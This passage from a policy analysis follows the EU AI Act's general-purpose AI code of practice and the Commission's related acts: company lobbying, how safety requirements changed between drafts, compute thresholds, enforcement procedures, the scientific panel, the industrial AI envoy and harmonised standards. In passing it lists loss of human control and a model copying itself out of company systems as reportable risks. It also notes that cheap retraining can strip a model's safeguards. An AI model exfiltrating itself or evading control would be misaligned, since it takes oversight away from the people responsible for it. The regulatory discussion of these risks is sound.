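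Meta used this leverage most openly. Nemitz and Oueslati say it announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, while Corporate Europe Observatory says its top lobbyist ruled out signing without significant changes. The accounts differ on whether Meta was still open to signing, and the drafters had a reason to make concessions only if it was.

Initially, 26 companies signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list did not include Meta or the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. When Google signed, it warned about the code's effect on European competitiveness, but thought the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of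 Practice*.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. The Act expressly allows providers of less risky models to do the reverse and leave out the safety chapter. By accepting xAI's choice, the Commission in effect treated the code as three separate codes. Unlike platforms under the disinformation code, a provider still cannot pick individual measures, so it has more reason to fight over the wording before it signs.

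The European Commission offered signatories a simpler relationship with the regulator, with enforcement focused on whether they follow the code. It also said it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith, and that any signatory could withdraw at any time.

Providers that don't sign the code have to report their own measures and explain why these are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

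The AI Office kept the template for public summaries of training data out of this bargaining. It wrote the template itself and consulted participants in writing on its early ideas. Every provider has to use the template, whether or not it signed the code, so no company could threaten to reject it by refusing to sign.

Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission should not "underplay its hand", because it could give the code general validity even if the companies did not sign it. The Digital Omnibus has since removed that power, so the Commission will no longer be able to threaten to use it when the next version is drafted.

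### Access since publication

Signatories now meet regularly with their regulator in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which is meant to make application of the code consistent. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed how information about models in real use could supplement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. A shared interpretation of a vague clause can matter as much as an amendment, and it can be reached without publishing a draft.

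The nearest equivalent for outsiders is the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which covers the whole law and also includes companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the forum did not hold its second meeting until 16 November 2026. Members elected two co-chairs, one from a digital rights group and one from a Portuguese AI company.

Some of the interpretation happens in public, where outsiders can at least read and criticise it. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of a single commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The analysis examines the wording, context and purpose of each measure and adds a checklist for the one that most needs clarification.

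Complaints are another route. The European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more clarity after a member of the European Parliament pointed to possible gaps between the code and the Act, including on reporting energy use (*Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

Enforcement has also given providers a new private channel to the AI Office. The office sent them its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and by November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. The answers will influence what officials consider normal and achievable. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others objected that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations,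 and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

The AI Office has said it will review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due no later than summer 2027. It will share any new text with the signatories and invite them to sign again. By then the companies will have spent about two years discussing the code with the AI Office, and each will again be free to refuse to sign.

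## The general-purpose AI code: what changed in the safety requirements

Between December 2024 and July 2025, the drafters of the AI Act's code of practice made its rules on outside testing and incident reporting stricter but let companies publish less. They also stopped requiring every provider to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, a change Google and Microsoft had asked for. Providers had extra access to the drafters but did not get everything they wanted.

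Much of the evidence about who asked for what comes from the drafters. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, explains its changes from the November first draft in notes that often separate what providers wanted from what others wanted. The drafters received 354 survey responses to the first draft, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The notes don't name any companies, and drafters who want people to stay involved have a reason to exaggerate how much they listened. Still, rule-makers seldom record that they changed a text because the regulated companies objected.

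### Five requirements, draft by draft

The code relies on two documents that each company writes. A Safety and Security Framework is its general policy for managing systemic risks. A Model Report explains why the risks of one particular model are acceptable. The final rules are in the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

| Requirement | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
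|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every provider must assess | Five "selected systemic risks", including discrimination | Discrimination becomes optional | Four "specified systemic risks", plus a required search for others |
| Outside evaluation before release | Only for risks that may exceed those of models already on the market, or that the provider lacks the expertise to assess | Required "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe" | Required unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" or the provider can't find a qualified evaluator |
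| Serious incidents | Report "without undue delay" | "Without undue delay", with details in separate measures | First report within 2 to 15 days |
| Publication | Framework and Model Reports "or similar documents" | Relevant information, "where necessary" | Summaries, "if and insofar as necessary" |
| Risk thresholds | Provider sets them, on a comparable scale "where possible" | Provider's own "pre-defined" criteria | Provider sets them, but they must be measurable and justified |

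The first draft was much less detailed, but it already called for some outside assessment, risk tiers and the publication of Model Reports. It also mentioned near misses, meaning serious incidents that almost happened. It did not divide risks into compulsory and optional ones, a split that Corporate Europe Observatory traces to the second draft.

### Where the text became stricter

Providers objected to the first draft's rules on outside assessment. They told the drafters that there were too few qualified assessors for a strict mandate, that the requirement might be unnecessary and onerous, and that it could become a system of approval before release. Other participants wanted mandatory outside testing. The second draft compromised by letting a provider avoid outside assessment of a risk if it showed that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the market.

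The third draft made outside assessment the default. In *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on the Disruptive Competition Project blog, the trade association CCIA repeated its argument that lawmakers had already rejected such a requirement, and criticised "highly prescriptive" rules on evaluation teams. The drafters kept both the requirement and the rules in the final text.

The exemption for safe models in the final code is narrow. A provider must compare the new model with a reference model it knows well, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. A flagship model much more capable than its predecessor would normally fail this test.

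The other exemption may matter more. A provider can go ahead without an external evaluator if it looks for one early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It then only has to account for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. Providers had complained about a shortage of evaluators, so some may well use this exemption. The final text also limits the external evaluators' required role to testing the model, whereas earlier drafts had included risk assessment more broadly.

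After release, providers must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The second draft could have made evaluators wait 60 days before publishing their findings. The final text normally limits the delay to 30 business days, about six weeks. But the drafters dropped a target of granting access within 30 days of a request.

On serious incidents, respondents to the first draft supported the commitment and mostly wanted clearer rules. The final text gives them deadlines, which run from the moment a provider learns that its model was involved:

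- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment, and for breaches of fundamental rights law

Providers must keep their incident records for five years, up from 12 months in the second draft. The second draft had also told them to focus on incidents that were easier to identify, and its list of examples left out breaches of fundamental rights. These changes favoured people who wanted stronger rules, but campaigners may not have caused them. The drafters may have copied the reporting deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days from Article 73 of the AI Act, which sets the same deadlines for high-risk AI systems.

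### Where the text became looser

The publication requirement is the clearest case of a change that companies obtained. Providers said that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The drafters wrote in the European Commission's second draft that they had eased the requirement "following provider feedback". Under that draft, companies could remove sensitive commercial information where the benefit to society was small, and could publish a shorter document such as a model card instead. They still had to publish something for every systemic-risk model, with a target of five days after release.

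The final text requires providers to publish only summaries, with no deadline, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Providers make the first judgement about whether it is necessary. The AI Office still receives the full documents, so the public lost more information than the regulator did. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the four working groups, had warned that the third draft was moving away from the spirit of the Act on transparency and fundamental rights.

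Providers also worried that sending a Model Report to the AI Office might imply that they needed its approval. In December, the drafters clarified that the report was due at release, not before. In the final text, a provider acting in good faith may send it up to 15 business days late if it submits an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable.

Every version left the main decision on thresholds to providers. The second draft said that companies should, where possible, define their risk tiers on a fixed scale that allowed comparison between them, and follow any AI Office guidance on what level of risk was unacceptable. The final text has no common scale. Providers' recorded complaints were more about outsiders having a say in release decisions than about thresholds. The drafters replied that a company only had to disclose whether governments or others had any input.

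Three changes outside the table also gave companies more freedom:

- The third draft removed all the numerical targets. One of them would have compared the engineering hours spent on drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities with those spent on the company's largest non-safety project, with a target of 75%.
- The third draft committed companies to at least the third security level on a scale developed by the research organisation RAND, and to higher levels later. In the final text a company defines its own security goal. The goal must still cover attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.
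- A separate commitment not to retaliate against whistleblowers became one example of a "healthy risk culture".

Not all of these changes weakened the code. The final text replaces a target for engineering hours with a requirement that testers be as good at drawing out a model's capabilities as the attackers they are worried about. A company could have met the hours target by assigning people to unproductive work, and the drafters had said they wanted to avoid unnecessary proxy measures. The new requirement addresses the quality of testing more directly, but compliance is harder to check.

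The loss of the whistleblower commitment is harder to defend. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs said they had faced "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They called whistleblower protection a remaining legal gap and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel.

Compared with the second draft, two of the five requirements in the table became stricter (outside evaluation and incident reporting) and two became looser (publication and thresholds). The fifth, the list of risks, became stricter in some respects and looser in others. This count is rough because one change can matter more than several others, and like any measure of preference attainment, it depends on the starting point. CCIA's blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, argued that comparing drafts was irrelevant and that the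 Act was the only proper benchmark. On that view, a softened measure is still a defeat for industry if the Act never required it.

Companies and independent experts sometimes wanted the same things. A European policy committee of the ACM, an association of computing professionals, says that several of its recommendations entered the code. ACM's *Impact of ETPC Recommendations on the EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists "adopting industry risk definitions" among the committee's main requests.

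### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The second draft required every provider to assess "large-scale, illegal discrimination". The drafters had in mind models used in important automated decisions, where one model's bias could spread to many products. For example, a bank and an employer might both reject people unlawfully because they had bought software built on the same model.

Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical wording, for the discrimination risk to become optional, and the third draft made it optional in March 2025. A provider now had to consider discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. The request came before the change and matched it closely, which is better evidence of influence than most cases in this field offer, though there are other possible explanations.

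The drafters accepted that the optional risks were serious but said they were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The other laws included the EU's data protection regulation and the Digital Services Act. This argument is reasonable because discrimination usually happens when someone uses a model for a particular decision, and the company making that decision knows more about it than the model's provider does.

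The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, replied that the other laws do not cover risks that arise from the models themselves. An employer can stop using a biased recruitment tool, but it usually can't retrain the model the tool is built on. The drafters' argument has also weakened since 2025, because the EU has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, until December 2027.

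The Act's definition of systemic risk provides another explanation. It covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but even a very simple model can discriminate. The second draft described discrimination as a risk from a model's "propensities" (tendencies) rather than its capabilities. The AI Office had doubts about the list of risks before companies responded to it. In a box in the same draft, it wrote that the risks might ultimately belong in its own guidelines, because the definition of systemic risk had to apply equally to companies that did not sign the code.

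But the definition was the same in December, when the drafters put discrimination on the list. It also mentions fundamental rights and a model's reach, which both support including discrimination. The law therefore allowed the change but did not require it.

Political pressure was also growing. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that European regulation could "kill" AI, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs over foreign taxes and fines on American technology companies. Both came early enough to affect the third draft, but the US mission's letter against the code came too late. The reported American complaints were about European digital regulation in general, so they may explain why the Commission wanted a lighter code, but not why the drafters chose this particular risk. Member states received the two companies' lobby papers and met the chairs, so they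 may have passed on the companies' request, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

The drafters kept "harmful manipulation" on the compulsory list, although CCIA argued on its blog that the wording was too broad and that providers could not reasonably assess such a risk by looking at a model alone. The case against including discrimination was similar, but manipulation fits the Act's definition better because a more capable model may be more persuasive. The drafters seem to have given way where the companies had a good legal argument. Pressure from Google and Microsoft probably made them more likely to remove discrimination from the compulsory list, but they might well have done so anyway.

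Campaigners did win something back afterwards. In an open letter to the responsible commissioner, civil society groups protested that protection against fundamental rights abuses, child sexual abuse material and privacy violations had become voluntary. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also expressed "great concern". In the final text, Samwald and colleagues require providers to search for systemic risks beyond the four on the compulsory list, which are:

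- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Providers must search for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must draw on a list of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material. They then decide which of these risks count as systemic for their model and explain in the Model Report how they searched.

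Google and Microsoft got discrimination off the compulsory list, but providers must still consider whether it is a systemic risk. They can conclude that it is not, though the AI Office can examine their reasoning.

### What a provider has to do now

The code answers many questions that Article 55 of the AI Act leaves open. Suppose again that a provider wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen.

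The provider first works out how this might happen, then tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art. Its testers need relevant expertise, which three years' work in the field can demonstrate. They also need enough time, and the code describes 20 business days as suitable for most tests. Where appropriate, testers get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. Outside evaluators also test the model, unless an exemption applies.

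Next, the provider estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with its own risk tiers, leaving a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate the model's capabilities. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider cannot go ahead until it has added safeguards and assessed the model again. The Model Report must explain the decision and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For its most capable models, the provider generally must update the report every six months.

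This is far more detailed than the Act, but the code does not specify how many times testers should try to obtain dangerous help or what result is unacceptable. The risk estimate may be a single word such as "moderate".

In a hypothetical case, companies A and B both measure how much their models improve an amateur's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task. A treats a doubling as unacceptable, while B sets its limit at five times the original chance. Each model triples the chance. A has to add safeguards and test again, but B can release its model even with a 20% safety margin, which lowers its limit to four times. Both thresholds are measurable, and both companies can write a justification. A common scale would at least have made the difference obvious. Without one, the AI Office now has to find it by comparing confidential reports.

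Industry practice also affects what the code's general terms mean. The glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best at the time. It defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, which should stop companies from meeting the standard just by copying one another. But companies have most of the expertise, so regulators will often have to look to them to find out what the state of the art is.

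Older models also get favourable treatment. A provider may use a model released before the code's publication as a safe reference, even if that model never went through the code's assessment process. To do so, the provider must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that provider discretion and industry involvement in standard-setting could weaken the limits on AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little human oversight. They also find that the code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, which get little attention in the Act itself. Both points seem right, because the code added many duties and let companies decide how demanding some of them are.

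### How an open phrase gets its meaning

Commitment 8 requires companies to allocate responsibility for systemic risk. Under its first measure, they must assign responsibility for overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. Companies assign these roles "as suitable" for their structure. They must also provide "appropriate" resources and promote a "healthy risk culture".

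The code describes one arrangement that is presumed sufficient, in which the executive who monitors risk may not also run research or product development. But a company can choose a different arrangement and argue that it suits the company's structure. The commitment alone therefore does not settle whether a head of research who decides how to train models can also monitor their risks.

The European Commission published a study of Commitment 8 in October 2026 to try to settle questions of this kind. The study interprets the wording using general principles of EU law, including proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read so that it has a real effect. These principles can conflict. *Effet utile* favours an independent risk executive, since people rarely monitor themselves well, while proportionality favours flexibility for a small company with few executives.

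The study also compares the commitment with best practices in other safety-critical industries, so AI companies' own habits are not the only guide to what the phrase means. Although the study is not legislation and companies can disagree with it, its checklist will be useful to officials who have to decide whether an arrangement is "suitable" and to companies that want to avoid an argument. An interpretation can thus become the working rule without anyone amending the code.

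### Comparison with companies' own frameworks

Leading developers had written safety frameworks before the code was finished. In *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compares the code's rules on identifying risks with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The OpenAI and Anthropic versions it used date from April and May 2025, and both were already revisions of earlier frameworks.

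The drafters deliberately built on this work. When choosing the second draft's compulsory risks, they considered, among other things, whether providers, scientists or others had already shown that aspects of the risk could be assessed. They also noted that companies typically published model cards with their most advanced models. The final publication rule therefore did little to raise standards, and a company could comply while publishing less than was already normal.

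The resemblance may also reflect the code's influence on the companies, since the versions from Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind date from between 14 July and 22 September 2025, after the final code appeared. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that the independent evaluator METR published that August, shows what a company could submit. It covers the four compulsory risks and includes a process for finding others.

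The code probably raised requirements on outside evaluation. Providers said that qualified evaluators were scarce, which suggests that such testing was not yet routine. Their objections alone would not show this, because companies might object to a legal commitment even if they already do what it requires. The code also sets fixed deadlines for reporting incidents to an EU regulator, which goes beyond a company's promise to manage risks well.

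The code made the largest difference to how companies revise their safety frameworks. A company can rewrite a purely voluntary framework whenever it likes, but a signatory that rewrites its framework must record how and why, keep it at least state of the art, and send the full new version to the AI Office within five business days. The code mostly turned existing practice into a shared minimum, with a few additions. It has less effect on Meta, which has its own framework but has not signed.

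### Evidence on compliance since August 2026

The AI Office is using its enforcement powers, which began in August 2026, to request information from companies and ask about safety incidents. These inquiries don't show how well the companies are complying.

People outside the AI Office can see whether a company has published a framework and whether it covers the four compulsory risks. They usually cannot see whether an evaluator had enough time with a model or whether an incident report arrived within five days, because the code requires companies to give that information to the AI Office but publish only summaries. The looser rule on publication has therefore made the stricter rules on testing and incidents harder to verify.

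Outside evaluators could fill some of the gap. The code lets them control publication of their findings, within the limits of their confidentiality agreements, and bars companies from retaliating against those who test released models under the code's rules. But each company chooses its own evaluators for pre-release tests, which gives evaluators who hope to be chosen again a reason to soften their criticism.

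## The Commission's own acts on the most capable models

Under the code of practice, a provider chooses who tests its model before release. The Commission can also test a model itself, or hire experts to do it, under an implementing regulation that took effect in August 2026. The AI Act gives the Commission several other powers over these models, such as changing which ones face the extra safety duties. So far it has mostly used the powers that concern its own procedures.

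### Which powers the Commission has used

The table lists the main powers to set detailed rules for general-purpose models. It is based on Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act as amended by the Digital Omnibus.

| Power | Instrument | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Change the training compute threshold or add benchmarks (Article 51) | Delegated act | Threshold still 10^25 after the omnibus |
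| Change the criteria for designating individual models (Article 52) | Delegated act | No known use |
| Change what documentation must contain or how to measure it (Article 53) | Delegated act | No known use |
| Approve a code of practice (Article 56) | Implementing act | Removed in July 2026 |
| Impose common rules if a code is inadequate (Article 56) | Implementing act | No known use |
| Set up the scientific panel (Article 68) | Implementing act | Adopted in 2025 |
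| Set procedures for evaluations and fines (Articles 92 and 101) | Implementing act | In force since 10 August 2026 |

The omnibus did not change the Commission's delegated powers over models. They run for five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can also revoke them at any time, so a company that fails to persuade the Commission can still lobby Parliament or the Council.

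Articles 53 and 55 of the amended Act still refer to an "approved" code, although the Commission can no longer approve one by implementing act. In a recital, the European Parliament and Council explain that providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

### Why the compute threshold invites lobbying

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). By a common rule of thumb, the total for a language model is six times its number of parameters (the values it learns in training) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on.

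Suppose two companies each train a model with 100 billion parameters. The first uses 16 trillion tokens and the second uses 17 trillion.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 6 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 |
| Training compute | 9.6 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| Presumed to be a systemic-risk model | No | Yes |

The second model was trained on about 6% more text than the first and would probably perform almost identically. But its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and meet the Article 55 duties unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception. If meeting those duties costs €10 million, training on the last trillion tokens costs the provider €10 million on top of the computing bill.

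The second company could avoid this by training slightly less, arguing about which computation counts, or asking the Commission to raise the threshold. Doubling the threshold to 2 × 10^25 would save this company €10 million but would not help a developer whose model took 5 × 10^26 operations. Companies near the threshold therefore have the most to gain from a modest increase, while the leading developers might prefer to keep smaller rivals under the same duties.

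A threshold based on capabilities would target the risk more directly, but companies could dispute every test result. Compute is easier to estimate, and a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so it makes sense as a first filter. The Act treats it only as a presumption.

Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms let a smaller training run reach the same capabilities, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware brings a growing number of ordinary models over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the most capable models. A company can therefore make a reasonable argument for whichever change suits it.

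Under Article 52, a provider can also seek an exemption for a single model by arguing, when it notifies the Commission, that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in an annex to the Act. If the provider has new reasons, it may ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, and every six months after that.

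These individual decisions would be harder to trace to lobbying than a new threshold. The Commission sets a new threshold through a delegated act, which has a public text and which Parliament and the Council can block. An exemption benefits the one company that requested it and needs only the Commission's agreement. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, but the list would not show why a model was missing.

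### Guidelines that no committee voted on

In July 2025 the Commission issued non-binding guidelines on which companies count as providers of general-purpose models, a question on which the Act gives little guidance. No committee had to vote on the guidelines, and Parliament could not veto them.

The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The AI Office had suggested 10^22 in its consultation that April. The tenfold increase helped developers of small models but did not affect the threshold for systemic-risk models. The change alone does not establish industry influence, since officials could have concluded on their own that 10^22 covered too many models.

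The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a systemic-risk model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the limit is therefore 10^25. A company that retrains this model with 5 × 10^24 operations takes on no new duties as a provider, but one that uses 1.2 × 10^25 must meet the duties for systemic-risk models.

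This rule is easy to apply, and it protects the many businesses that make small adjustments to large models. But it measures the size of a modification, not its effect. Retraining a model to ignore its safeguards can take very little compute, so a company could make a model considerably more dangerous without becoming its provider. The guidelines could have used a risk-based test instead, although small companies would have found that harder to apply and would probably have objected.

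The omnibus modestly changed how the Commission prepares guidelines on the Act. The Commission must now involve the AI Board and pay particular attention to the needs of smaller companies, local authorities and the sectors most affected. The clause does not mention civil society groups or the people AI systems may harm.

### The 2026 regulation on evaluations and fines

The Commission put its procedures for testing models and for fining providers into one regulation. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The regulation affects how easily the Commission can check whether providers meet their existing safety duties, but it adds no new ones.

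Access to models was probably the most sensitive question. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission request access to a model through APIs, the interfaces that customers' software uses, "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The draft regulation went into more detail and, according to the law firm CMS, would also let the Commission require access to a model's weights, the numerical values it has learned, and to the infrastructure that hosts it.

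A tester with only API access sees roughly what a customer sees, but access to the weights lets the tester retrain the model and find out what it would do without its safeguards. Because anyone who copies the weights has the model, providers guard them closely and had an obvious reason to resist this part of the draft.

The draft required "timely and effective" access and allowed safeguards for the integrity and confidentiality of evaluations, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. Such safeguards could presumably stop a provider from watching the testers' prompts and adjusting the model during the test. The draft also set conditions for the independence of outside experts and required an open selection procedure.

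Governments had an early chance to influence these rules. *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that national officials were due to discuss the procedures on 15 December 2025, while the Commission was still drafting them. The Commission also held a public consultation on the draft. Its final text records that the measures match the opinion of the AI Committee, so a qualified majority of member states supported them. This is standard wording and doesn't show what any government asked for.

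The final regulation has the same basic scope as the draft, and no whole subject seems to have been dropped. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes the draft's opening article in nearly the words of the adopted version. The adopted regulation also covers the technical means of access, written replies to preliminary findings, access to the Commission's file and limitation periods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. If companies won concessions, they are in details of the wording, such as how soon access must follow a request, and the similarity in scope does not show whether companies won any.

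The regulation entered into force eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers over new models began. PPC Land reports that full enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025.

### Settlements and complaints

Enforcement can settle what a duty means. Before the AI Office requests information, access or corrective measures, it may begin a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model then offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. If a provider offers to retest its model every three months, for example, officials may come to treat that as the norm for all providers, even though no other company or outside expert commented on it.

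The omnibus created a similar procedure for many AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. Under that procedure, the AI Office must publish its decisions on binding commitments. Article 93, which covers the models themselves, does not require this. The omnibus also lets officials enter a company's premises when they investigate one of these systems, while the Act's powers over models refer only to requests for information and access.

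Companies that build products on a model have a formal right to complain about its provider. The Act gives no equivalent right to charities or members of the public, although they can complain about AI systems. The AI Office has opened separate channels for both kinds of complaint and a secure tool for whistleblowers, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The whistleblower tool partly meets the request from the chairs of the code's safety chapter, but it does not itself protect employees from dismissal.

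### Independent scientists

The scientific panel is the Act's main source of expert advice from outside the industry. The Commission set it up in 2025 through an implementing regulation. It can have up to 60 experts, who advise the AI Office on which models belong in the systemic-risk class and help develop methods for testing them.

The panel can also, on its own initiative, send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. It can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but it would find a written warning from independent scientists awkward to ignore.

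Panel members may not take instructions from anyone. They must be independent of AI providers, as must any outside experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model. However, the Act does not define independence or specify whether a former employee qualifies, or a professor whose laboratory a developer funds. A strict reading would exclude many of the people who know frontier models best, and a loose one would weaken the panel's main advantage over the companies' own experts.

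The omnibus simplified the fees member states pay for the panel's help. If the Commission charges them, it must charge the same rate it pays the experts. Predictable fees may encourage smaller countries to use the panel instead of relying on what companies tell them.

### The special envoy for industrial AI

In June 2026 the Commission named Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of the supervisory board of the German engineering company Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI. Siemens sells AI products, so its chairman could hardly have joined the scientific panel. The envoy's post instead falls under the Commission's looser rules for special advisers, which require the commissioner to ensure an adviser's duties don't conflict with outside activities.

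Cuomo (2026) reported that the Commission decided Snabe could stay at Siemens if he reduced his responsibilities there. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026), he would also suspend his membership of several other boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ends in March 2027. The Commission said it had added safeguards for the period after he leaves.

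Four campaign groups asked the Commission to revoke the AI envoy's appointment, arguing in The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026) that no safeguard could remove the conflict of interest. The Good Lobby's *The 1st EU's AI envoy has a conflict of interest* adds that Siemens had lobbied to narrow the AI Act and spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying in Brussels. Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament also raised concerns, according to Bertuzzi's *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026).

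The Commission did not answer the groups' letter, and the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September. The Ombudsman initially asked the Commission to reply, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), a case the Ombudsman published on 12 November, concerns whether the Commission followed its rules on staff and special advisers and whether it was open enough about the appointment.

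There is a case for an adviser like Snabe, because the Commission wants European factories to use more AI and few civil servants have run a large industrial company. His advice as envoy also cannot explain why the EU decided to revise the AI Act, because the EU's data protection authorities had already given their opinion on the omnibus in January 2026.

The conflict is more serious for the delegated acts that follow. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product safety laws allow it to limit the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It must also add AI safety requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. Siemens has a direct interest in both tasks because it supplies factory equipment and software. The Commission will probably do some of the drafting while Siemens's chairman is the envoy. Neither task concerns frontier models, and there is no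 public evidence that he has advised on either task.

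## Harmonised standards for AI: who writes them and why they are late

Company employees help to write harmonised standards, whereas companies have to lobby the Commission over the acts it writes itself. For AI, they do this on JTC 21, the joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. By October 2026 the committee had finished only one of the standards that the Commission had wanted by August 2025. These standards cover high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not frontier models. But a standard for frontier models would probably go through the same process, so JTC 21's record is the best available guide to how one would turn out.

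### One standard from request to citation

The European Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced that request two years later. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten subjects, including risk management, training data, human oversight and cybersecurity. Another is the quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and documents its AI. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have one. The standard for these systems, EN 18286, is the first to reach the end of the process.

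| Stage | Date for EN 18286 | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Request | May 2023, replaced June 2025 | Commission, after consulting standards bodies, EU-funded interest groups and the AI Board; a committee of member states gives an opinion |
| Drafting | Until October 2025 | Experts from companies, consultancies, universities, public bodies and campaign groups |
| Public enquiry | Opened 30 October 2025 | Anyone can comment, through a national standards body |
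| Formal vote | Closed 11 June 2026 | National standards bodies only |
| Adoption | 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC |
| Assessment and citation | Cited 14 October 2026 | Commission |

The enquiry date comes from CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025), the date of the vote from SIST's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the last two dates from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July. European Parliament Research puts publication in October 2026, but that is when the Commission cited the standard, which gave it legal effect.

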